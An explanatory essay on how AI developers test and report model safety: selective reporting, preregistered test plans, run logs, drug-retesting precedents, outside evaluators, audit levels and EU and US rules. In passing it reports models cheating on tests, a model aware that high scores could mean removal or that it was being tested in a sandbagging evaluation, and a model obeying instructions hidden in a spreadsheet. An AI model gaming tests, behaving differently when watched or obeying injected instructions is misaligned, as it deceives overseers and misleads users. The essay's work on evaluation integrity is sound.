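McCaslin and colleagues drew on earlier reviews that found developers often leave out basic information about their methods. A developer may claim that a model scored above the human average without specifying which humans, or report a low score without enough detail for readers to tell whether the model lacked the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. OpenAI's report on o3 used a public test of laboratory protocols but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can compare the score with other results only if the developer documents such a change.

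They also mention developers that publish results only for models with safeguards in place, which makes a model look safer than it would be if someone bypassed them. In 2025 they thought other forms of selection, such as testing many variants and reporting the best, were a problem in ordinary benchmarks that might spread to safety evaluations.

The Future of Life Institute's review of eight developers found larger gaps. Five developers mentioned tests of hacking ability, four mentioned tests for scheming or misalignment, and only three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mentioned tests of whether a model could automate AI research. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud mentioned none of these. Meta reported using expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help with weapons, but gave no details of their scope or method. In Dye's terms, readers can be nearly certain that Meta ran the weapons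 tests, so its silence about the results should count against it. They can be much less sure that DeepSeek ran any tests, and failing to test for a danger is a separate problem from not reporting the results.

The institute also looked at whether developers had tested the version they released. For biological and chemical risks, it recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had run the final rounds of their evaluations on the released version. Its entries for Google DeepMind and Meta contain no such statement, which leaves open whether those companies did the same.

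Even if a report says the final model was tested, the final rounds may have left out the most important tests, the slow trials with human participants. Anthropic ran these trials on an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.6. Labeling every result with the model version tested, as STREAM requires, is much more useful than making one statement about the whole report.

A system card can also change after the launch. According to the change log for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected its scores on a health benchmark on 22 September, 19 days after the release, because of an error in the test setup. On 9 September it expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also removed a chart that it thought might confuse readers. Dated corrections are good practice, and none of these suggests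 that OpenAI should have made a different decision. But most journalists and customers read a system card in its first few days. The current card's opening summary also directs readers to the limits that arise because Astra may recognise when it is being tested. The corresponding paragraph in OpenAI's shorter overview has the same favourable findings without that sentence.

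## Fixing the test plan before the results are seen

Preregistration lets readers see which results are missing from a report, because the developer records and dates its test plan and analysis rules before anyone sees a result. Drug trials have worked this way for years, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls the practice "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

Psychologists adopted preregistration after many of their published findings turned out to be unreliable. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a 2015 project that repeated earlier psychology experiments. The original studies reported statistically significant results 97% of the time, but the repeats did so only 36% of the time. The gap arose partly because researchers had been free to choose when to stop collecting data, which data to exclude and which outcome to report,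 and many had used that freedom in good faith.

AI testers have the same freedom, and they can try another option with far less effort. Vaccaro showed how much this can matter by testing whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for odd answers, which gave 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. Some versions showed stronger anchoring than people usually have, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have supported any of these conclusions by reporting only a handful of versions.

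### What a plan has to settle

A plan for a safety evaluation starts by naming the exact model version, including its safeguards, because one product name can cover several versions. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers meant to come from Gemini 3 Pro because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them.

The plan then lists the tests, the wording of every prompt and the scoring method. It also sets the elicitation budget, which is the tools, tokens and attempts the model will get. Gringras planned to allow 2,048 tokens per answer when a model worked inside a scaffold, but a configuration error capped answers at 1,024. Without the planned figure, readers would have assumed the lower cap was deliberate.

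The test plan needs to record when the pass limit was set, as well as the limit itself. A dated plan would have shown whether Anthropic lowered the warning threshold in its virus-protocol trial before or after it saw the scores.

The team also has to fix the number of runs and the stopping rule, which can be a set total or a sequential method that allows early stopping. It needs a list of faults that justify a rerun, and a rule for answers that the scoring program can't read. In Gringras's study, the choice of rule for unreadable answers changed the direction of a result. One scaffold lowered Gemini 3 Pro's safety score on multiple-choice questions by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when Gringras left them out.

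Finally, the developer commits to what it will report, whatever the results turn out to be.

### A sample plan

Here is a short plan for an invented test that measures how often a developer's model falsely claims to have finished coding work.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Model version | Snapshot 14, the release candidate, with its launch safeguards |
| Tests | 600 unpublished coding tasks, split at random into three runs of 200; a fixed program compares the model's claims with its files |
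| Elicitation budget | One attempt per task, the standard coding scaffold, up to 2 million tokens |
| Pass limit | At most 20 false claims in 600 tasks |
| Number of runs | Three, and all of them count |
| Grounds for a rerun | The wrong snapshot or a server failure, confirmed by someone who has not seen the scores; repeat every affected task once, in all three runs |
| Stopping rule | Finish all three runs; if time runs out, report the test as incomplete |
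| Reporting | The score of each run, totals before and after any repeats, all abandoned runs, and all changes to the plan with their dates |

The limit of 20 was chosen because a false-claim rate of 5% would be unacceptable. If the tasks are independent, a model with that rate has about a 3% chance of passing. A model with a 2% rate has a 99% chance, but one with a 3% rate has only about a 73% chance. A developer that expects a rate near 3% should plan more tasks at the start, since adding them after a narrow failure would give the model a second chance to pass.

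Suppose the model makes 11 false claims in 200 tasks (5.5%) on the first run. Without a plan, the team might call this a practice run and start again. If the next two runs produce 5 and 7 false claims, the team could report 12 in 400, or 3%, which looks like a pass. Under the plan, all three runs count, so the total is 23 in 600 and the model fails.

The result would be different if the test had a real fault. Before anyone sees the scores, a colleague reads the server records and finds that the server restarted during 31 tasks, spread over the three runs, and deleted some finished work. In six of those tasks the model had told the truth, but the grading program found no files and counted a false claim in each. The team has to repeat all 31 tasks, including the 25 that the model had passed. If the repeats produce two false claims, the total is 23 − 6 + 2 = 19, and the model passes. The developer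 reports both the original total of 23 and the corrected total of 19.

This rerun is fair because the colleague would have searched the records the same way after a good first run. The plan also rules out reruns for faults that are hard to separate from the behaviour under test. For example, if a tool breaks and the model claims the work is done anyway, that should count as a false claim.

If the colleague finds no fault, the failure stands. The developer can retrain the model and test it again with new tasks and a new plan, or launch anyway and explain why. Preregistration makes it much harder to describe a failed test as a passed one, but the developer still decides whether to launch.

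### A log of every run

Readers can check whether the team followed its plan only if they have a record of what it did. The testing software should open a log entry when each run starts, so that the score can't influence whether the run is recorded. The entry should give the model snapshot, the settings, who started the run and its purpose, such as practice, exploration or a planned test. When the run ends, the software should add the result or the reason the run was abandoned.

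The published log should include abandoned runs, because a team can select its evidence by stopping runs early. Suppose the staff watch scores as they come in and stop runs that begin badly, each time blaming a slow server. Every run they finish will be genuine, but together the finished runs will make the model look better than it is. Staff who can stop a run shouldn't see its partial score. The log can be brief. If it shows that a developer planned three runs and started nine, readers will know to ask about the other six.

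The log should also include practice runs. In Vaccaro's proposed template, researchers report how many prompts they tried, which models they used during development and whether early results shaped the final plan. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one is often sound, but the chosen prompt may be the one that happened to give the desired answer. A safety team can reduce this risk by debugging its test on an older model.

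Current reporting falls far short of this standard. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 published results from AI benchmarks of all kinds. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported, the outside groups had filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers had filled in none. The resulting reporting framework includes preregistration and run logs, but Reuel and colleagues left commitments made before a run to separate registries because their system relies on information that evaluators already publish.

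### A preregistered test of safety scores

Gringras's study shows what a test plan can and can't do in practice. Gringras tested whether a model's safety scores change when the model works inside a scaffold. Six leading models answered questions from four public benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, flattery and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold. Gringras collected 62,808 answers, excluded 2,696 and analysed 60,112.

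The plan Gringras deposited in a public registry treated any change of less than two percentage points as too small to matter. Two scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which is within that margin. The third, which splits a question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. Some of that drop came from the test itself, because the copies often didn't receive the answer options. When Gringras restored the options in a smaller test of five models, four recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss and the fifth recovered none.

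The choice of scoring method mattered even more in places. For the questions about refusals, the plan called for another AI model to judge the answers. An earlier version of the paper instead used a program that searched for typical refusal phrases, contrary to the plan. Gringras later returned to the planned judge and compared the two methods on five findings:

- On one measure of agreement, the phrase search showed a fall of 28.6 points where the judge found no change.
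- For a finding about the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, the phrase search gave a fall of 14.2 points and the judge a rise of 3.6.
- The phrase search put the rate of one kind of information leak at 39.3%, and the judge put it at 4.4%.
- A fourth finding, about types of safety behaviour, needed qualification under the judge.
- Only the finding about excessive refusals held up under both methods.

Both scoring methods had looked reasonable, so a researcher without a plan could have kept whichever gave the results they preferred. However, the five findings were exploratory, and Gringras had not preregistered them. They are good evidence that scoring can create or reverse a result, but they don't show how often this happens. The plan didn't stop Gringras from using the wrong scorer at first, but it meant Gringras had to explain the switch as a departure from it.

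In a separate, smaller experiment, Gringras put the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. GPT-5.2 was the best of five models at resisting flattery in the multiple-choice version, scoring 57% to Claude Opus 4.6's 42%. In the open-ended version, Opus led GPT-5.2 75% to 60%. Each company could have chosen the format that favored its model. Gringras fixed this experiment's design before collecting the data but did not preregister it, and the two formats used different scorers, so the difference between formats isn't due to the wording alone.

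The paper lists nine departures from the main plan, though in four cases Gringras ended up following it. The other five include a new statistical model, a sixth AI model and the mistaken token cap. Gringras had also discovered that the questions registered as a test of flattery actually tested factual knowledge about AI. Gringras put the replacement in an addendum and kept the original questions as a comparison. A team can commit to the wrong test in its plan, so the plan has to allow corrections that readers can see.

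### Showing that a risk is small enough

A plan also has to specify what results would count as reassuring. One option is the equivalence test that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, which checks whether any effect is small enough to accept. The two milder scaffolds in Gringras's study passed such a test. The first lowered scores by a statistically significant amount, but the plausible range for the drop, 0.3 to 1.2 points, was within the two-point margin. The effect was probably real but too small to matter on average.

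The sample plan uses the same logic. The model passes with at most 20 false claims in 600 tasks because a higher total would not rule out a true rate of 5%. If the developer required only that the rate not be significantly above 5%, the model could pass with 39 false claims. With 60 tasks, that weaker rule would allow six false claims, a rate of 10%, while an equivalence test would allow none.

The plan should also specify which models' average counts. In Gringras's study, resistance to flattery rose by an average of only 0.4 points across five models under the scaffold that splits up questions. But it fell by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 for Meta's Llama 4, so a developer that relied on the average would have learned almost nothing about its own model.

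Recent advice on the standard of proof conflicts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, to keep false findings out of the literature. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the usual 5% and warn that strict corrections for running many tests can hide real dangers. The two approaches conflict most when the claim is that a model helps people do harm, because a strict standard makes that harder to establish, whereas it is the cautious choice when the claim is that a model is harmless. The test plan should specify the standard, because a developer that chose it after seeing the results could pick whichever one suited it.

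### Retesting a bad batch of medicine

Drug makers have had to deal with unwelcome test results for much longer than AI companies. They test samples of each batch before selling it, and a result outside the permitted limits, such as 90% to 110% of the labelled dose, is "out of specification". *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) explains how the FDA, the US drug regulator, expects companies to respond.

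The laboratory must look for a cause before it discards the result. The analyst and a supervisor check the calculations, instruments and solutions, preferably while they still have the original material. If they find clear evidence of a laboratory error, a retest can replace the bad result, but the company has to keep the original data and record an explanation. If they find none, the company widens the investigation to the manufacturing process. It may also retest the sample, often with a different analyst, up to a limit it should already have set in writing. All the results then count towards the decision.

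FDA inspectors found companies that repeated a test until the batch passed and then ignored the earlier failures, which the agency calls "testing into compliance". The agency also warns against using an average to hide a failure. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, which is just within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% have the same average but suggest a problem with the test or the batch.

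A company can sometimes release a batch despite a bad test result. In one of the FDA's examples, the first test gives 89.5% and seven retests all give about 99%. If a thorough investigation finds no fault in the laboratory or the factory, and every other test of the batch looks normal, the company might reasonably release it. The guidance is not binding, but the regulations behind it require companies to investigate every out-of-specification result and reject products that fail their standards.

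Much of this approach goes back to a dispute between the US government and Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs. In 1989 inspectors criticised Barr for failing to investigate bad results and to explain its retests. The government later asked a federal court to make Barr suspend or recall many of its products (*United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc*, opinion by Judge Wolin, 1993).

The government argued that a batch failed whenever a single test result was out of specification, while Barr argued that further tests had to confirm the bad result. Judge Wolin rejected the government's definition because laboratories make mistakes, but ruled that a company could not simply retest. It first had to begin an investigation, finish it within 30 business days and keep a written record. It also had to decide beforehand when retesting would end. Wolin noted that seven passes out of eight might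 be enough to overcome an unexplained failure, but three out of four or five out of six would not.

AI developers could adopt most of this directly by looking for the cause first, limiting reruns in advance and keeping every result. But they would need to investigate more than failures, which are all the drug rules require them to investigate. Most faults in a test for dangerous capabilities lower the score, so investigating only failures would miss many false passes. The sample plan avoids this by having someone check all the runs for faults before seeing any scores.

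Strict rules can also discourage testing. Pink Sheet's *QC LAB DATA MUST BE KEPT AND INVESTIGATIONS DOCUMENTED*, a trade report on a workshop held after the ruling, quotes Joel Davis, a former FDA compliance official, warning that companies might cut back on optional tests for fear that inspectors would misread the results. An AI developer that had to defend every odd score might likewise stop looking for such scores. A required minimum of testing would help, as would a rule that exploratory runs be logged but not counted towards the pass limit.

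### Heart trials before and after registration

The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from medicine. In a 2015 paper, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

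ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, opened in 2000. Researchers who register a trial there have to name its main measure in advance, so they can't replace it with another if the results disappoint. Kaplan and Irvin found some support for this explanation, since 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. Before registration, a few of those benefits might have been presented as the main result.

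But the study can't prove that registration caused the drop, because other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had to work better than before to show a benefit. Researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest benefits. The comparison also rests on only 19 successful trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one other explanation, since the share of trials that used a placebo had hardly changed. A stronger study would have compared registered and unregistered trials from the same years.

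If registration did cause part of the drop, it would probably affect the results of AI safety tests differently. Developers usually hope to find no danger, so honest reporting should lead to more findings of danger, whereas in drug trials it leads to more findings of no effect, because drug researchers usually hope to find an effect.

### Surprises, new versions and leaks

Red teamers can preregister tests and still follow up whatever surprises them, as good testers do. They need to separate exploratory tests, which look for problems, from confirmatory tests, which check a specific claim. Suppose a tester notices that a model obeys harmful instructions hidden in a spreadsheet. The tester should report this at once, since one real failure proves that the model can fail. If the developer then wants to claim that such failures are rare, or that it has fixed the problem, it should first write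 a dated plan and then try several hundred new spreadsheets.

A plan is also useful when red teamers find nothing. If the developer records beforehand how many testers will take part, for how many hours, and with what access to the model, it can't later make the campaign look more thorough than it was. The testers can still try anything.

Even if models change every week, most of a detailed plan can stay the same from one snapshot to the next, with only the version and date to fill in. Vaccaro's template also allows plans with stages. For example, a team might decide to switch to a harder set of questions if a model gets more than 90% of the practice questions right. When something unexpected happens, the team can add a dated amendment, as Gringras did. An amendment made before the scores arrive does little harm. One made afterwards may still be right, but the developer should label the new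 analysis exploratory and publish the original one beside it.

Publishing a plan could also show attackers what a developer is worried about, and the test questions could end up in a later model's training data. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes run a confidential registry, with restricted access and independent review of each plan before data collection begins. Outsiders would know that a plan existed and when the developer filed it, without seeing the questions.

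A developer could protect a plan without a registry by publishing a hash of it, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. The hash would prove that the plan is unaltered, but the developer could write ten plans, publish their hashes under different names and later reveal only the one that produced favorable results. A registry that records who filed each plan would show how many each developer had filed. If the evaluation team also kept the plan confidential, the registry would keep it from the developer's own training staff, who might otherwise improve the model on exactly those tests.

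Cheap automated tests may need a preregistered plan more than expensive tests do, although the expensive ones usually carry more weight in the decision to launch. The low price makes it easier for a developer to keep trying until it gets a result it likes, while an uplift trial with twenty biologists is much harder to repeat. Some economists doubt that preregistration is worthwhile for cheap experiments, and Vaccaro quotes a 2023 paper that saw little benefit when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". That reasoning holds if everyone can rerun the experiment and compare results, but outsiders can't do that with an unreleased model or a secret test.

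A dishonest developer can still run a test in secret, see the result and then register a plan for it. Vaccaro concedes this but argues that a written record makes deception riskier. The protection is modest if the developer keeps all the records itself. A log that the testing software writes automatically is harder to fake, especially if an auditor can compare it with the company's computing bills.

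## Outside testers, audits and legal duties

Letting outsiders inspect a developer's records would make it harder for the developer to falsify them or to fool itself unintentionally. Groups such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute already test models that they did not build, but they usually depend on the developer for access. A developer can therefore shape the evidence without changing any results, by deciding who tests its model, when and for how long.

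### Staying on the developer's good side

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that companies let outsiders test their private models by choice, so "you have to stay on their good side." Chan said this dependence leads to short testing periods, limited connections and expensive benchmarks. A group that shares one capped connection with other testers can ask for more access, but has little leverage if the developer refuses.

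Depending on a company for access can also affect how testers describe a doubtful result. Suppose a group finds one alarming transcript among 500 on the last day of its access. It could fairly call this a warning or a possible glitch. If it hopes to test the next model too, it has a reason to call it a possible glitch, even if nobody at the company asks it to.

There is more evidence of limited access than of softened findings. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested in a comparable way, the UK institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, and Apollo declined to give Opus 4.6 a verdict. All of this became public, but readers can't tell how many other unwelcome findings did not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. The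 contracts rarely become public, and some developers don't name their evaluators.

The kind of access can matter as much as its length. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read its models' written reasoning since GPT-5. In Apollo's sandbagging test, GPT-5.5 understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its launch, but it still got almost every answer right. Testers who saw only the answers would have recorded a clean pass. In 52% of those runs, and in none of the comparison runs, the reasoning showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to a situation it took to be real.

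### OpenAI's advice to evaluators

That example comes from the guidance for outside evaluators that OpenAI published in May 2026. The guidance distinguishes three claims an evaluator might want to make, each of which needs a different kind of test:

- To find the most a model can do, evaluators should use the best tools and the largest budget that a capable user would reasonably have.
- To compare models, they should give each one the same tasks, scoring and budget.
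- To test safeguards, they should attack as a determined opponent would, within a stated budget.

A test built for one of these claims can give a false pass on another. For example, GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated network attacks when the surrounding software condensed earlier parts of a long session while keeping what the model still needed. A setup without that feature might be fair for comparing models but would understate what an attacker could do with GPT-5.5.

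OpenAI also recommends reporting the number of attempts and, where possible, the expected cost of each success. An attack with a low success rate can still be affordable. If an attack works in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, an attacker would pay an average of only $2,500 for each success.

The guidance is mostly about what evaluators should tell their readers. OpenAI promises to share advice on elicitation, provide written reasoning where evaluators need it, and do more research. It asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding tool. That is a sensible minimum as long as they remain free to use something better. The guidance sets no minimum testing time, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still have only three days to test. It also has no rule about who controls publication.

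### What an audit adds

An audit examines a developer's records and decisions as well as its model. A tester can establish that one snapshot passed a test, but an auditor can also ask how many snapshots the developer tested, who chose this one, and whether the executives who approved the launch had seen the failures.

Tests of a single model can be accurate and still mislead. Brundage and colleagues describe one version of this problem as "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor checks the best-behaved product while a riskier model runs elsewhere, perhaps as an internal tool with wider permissions. A developer can also change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so the auditor's conclusion no longer applies to the product people use.

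Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit can support. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Access | Rough cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of the model, with safeguards on or off; some private documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents |
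| 2: moderate | Months | More detailed model outputs, samples of logs, computing and decision records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Careless practice; selected results |
| 3: high | Several years, continuously | All models, processes and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs |
| 4: very high | Continuously | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections by independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception by a well-resourced company |

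Auditors could expect to detect selectively reported results only at level 2 or above, where they repeat some of the company's tests and check its records. At level 1 they take most of the company's statements on trust.

Repeating a test can expose a lucky result. In the earlier example of reruns, an unsafe model had a 20% chance of passing each run, and the team published only the pass that followed two fails. An auditor who ran the same test once would have an 80% chance of seeing the model fail.

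A complete log of evaluations can expose results that the developer left out of its report. Suppose a developer runs 200 evaluations and omits the ten worst. An auditor who picks 20 runs at random from the log has a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. With 40 runs, the chance is 90%. The auditor will find none of them if the sample comes only from the published results, or if the developer ran the ten tests off the record. At the higher levels, auditors also check how the developer used its computers, because unlogged tests still use computing power.

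A level 2 audit still depends on the sampled records being typical and the company not deceiving anyone. Relying on this is reasonable if the main worry is good-faith bias, but not if it is fraud. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Several of them are employed by METR, Apollo and other groups that would gain work from more auditing, though they are unusually specific about what each kind of audit would miss.

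### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders learn more if they work alongside the developer's staff. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team roughly the access of an employee, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and office space. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

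*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes terms under which Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

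Access to private documents has already revealed a discrepancy in a company's public claims that testing its models could not have shown. In a report published in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR read the private version and found it less confident. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

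The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false. But it left out the uncertainty that would matter most to a reader worried about the figure reaching two. This is good evidence that the company's wording made its position look clearer than it was, though there is no evidence that the wording changed a decision.

Readers still have to take much of METR's own work on trust. The terms for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were broader and let Anthropic redact any information that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than publishing nothing, because readers know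 roughly what evidence is missing. But they can't check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a looser promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies committed to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

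Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees are socially close to the people they assess, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's comparison of the two August reports shows that a dependent evaluator can still publish something unwelcome. The objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement is harder to answer. Anthropic likens embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but banks can't remove those examiners.

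### The European testing terms

Legal duties are harder for a developer to withdraw from. The most detailed terms for testing are in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by working groups whose chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though signing doesn't prove compliance. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, The Next Web reported that month.

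Several of the Code's terms address choices that release pressure can distort. For example, evaluation teams must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, whereas OpenAI's team had one week for GPT-4o. Because the 20 days are not a fixed minimum, a developer could argue that a familiar test needs less time.

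Teams must also have the computing budget to rerun tests, and engineers to find software faults and refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". Looking for these problems is valuable because a team in a hurry has the least reason to question low danger scores.

Before launch, the developer prepares a report for the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's most serious risks, and describe the access and resources that internal and outside testers had. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice prevents the developer from picking the most flattering samples, but if a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, five samples have only a 23% chance of including an example. The AI Office can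 ask for more, and 100 samples would have a 99% chance of including one.

The developer still decides which results are relevant. It can also send the full report up to 15 business days late if it has supplied an interim report justifying the launch and the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. The detailed results could arrive three weeks after the public starts using the model, and the public may get only a summary.

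Outside evaluators must take part unless one of two exemptions applies. The first covers a developer that searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision. The second covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already considered safe. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must not know of any other difference that would materially raise it.

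The developer has to make this comparison separately for each risk, which helps catch models that are weak overall but strong at one dangerous task. But new models reach top scores on quick benchmarks before they do on other tests. If both models score 99%, the developer learns almost nothing about which is more dangerous. The developer can also use a model that was on the market before the Code appeared as the safe one, without a full assessment, if it knows enough about that model and has no reasonable grounds for concern.

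### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the same companies, and California's law inspired the other two. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose their evidence while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The details below come from *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in the trade publication The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July article by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

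| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration has opened | For developers with over $500 million in annual revenue: publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
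| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

Having to publish a framework makes it harder for a developer to change a threshold unnoticed after seeing a score, and having to report incidents limits what it can withhold once something has gone wrong. Neither duty affects how long the developer tests a model or how often it repeats a test. California's whistleblower protection may do more to address release pressure, because the people who described the GPT-4o tests to the Washington Post feared retaliation.

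The Illinois audits could go further because they bring in an outsider every year. They will catch selectively reported results only if the auditors look deeply enough, and an audit with only level 1 access probably would not. The audits will also come late. If a company launches models evenly through the year, the average model will have been in use for about six months when the next audit begins. A yearly audit is therefore better suited to finding bad habits than to stopping a particular launch, although staff may keep more careful records if they know someone will read them.

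### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed federal legislation that would act sooner (Amodei, 2026). It rests on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a "speed limit" on AI improving itself, and control over the general pace of development. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already observes a 14-day version, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

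Fourteen days include ten business days, half the period in the European Code. Sixty to ninety days include about 43 to 64 business days, which would leave time to investigate a strange result and run a second round of tests. A fixed wait also removes one reason to hurry, since the company can't use the model any sooner by finishing the tests early, but it doesn't ensure that the company uses the time well.

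The phrase "much stronger" would need a careful definition. Suppose the wait applied to any model at least 20% more capable than the last, on some agreed measure. A company could release four models in a row, each 19% more capable than the one before, and double its models' capability without ever having to wait. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through the full wait.

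Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the proposal's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Axios reported in its December article *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", the term for an industry bending public rules to its own advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related objection to Amodei's September essay from the opposite political direction. He favours regulation but doubts that the industry should write it. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

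One common form of capture is a rule that small competitors can't afford. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $10 million in revenue 10% of that revenue, but only 0.2% for a company at New York's $500 million revenue threshold. Such a threshold therefore answers most of this objection, provided lawmakers keep it.

The waiting period is less clearly in Anthropic's interest. It would bind the leading company first, but each rival would face the same wait on reaching the same level, so the rule could also help preserve a lead. The charge of self-interest is more convincing on the questions of who defines "much stronger" and who decides which evaluators are qualified. If the companies make those decisions, they can choose definitions that suit them. Even if Anthropic wants the safeguards for its own benefit, they could still catch a false pass.

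Congress may soon consider AI legislation. Democrats will control both houses from January, and their leaders have supported calls for it, though the White House may resist (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Who pays and who chooses

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's pay should never depend on the audit's result, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope to be hired again. Letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

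Letting a developer choose its auditor can raise the chance that an unsafe model passes, much as rerunning a test can, even if nobody is corrupt. Suppose four evaluators use different methods, and each has an independent 20% chance of passing an unsafe model. If a regulator assigns one at random, the chance of a false pass is 20%. If the developer can talk to all four and hire whichever seems most favourable, the chance could rise to 59%.

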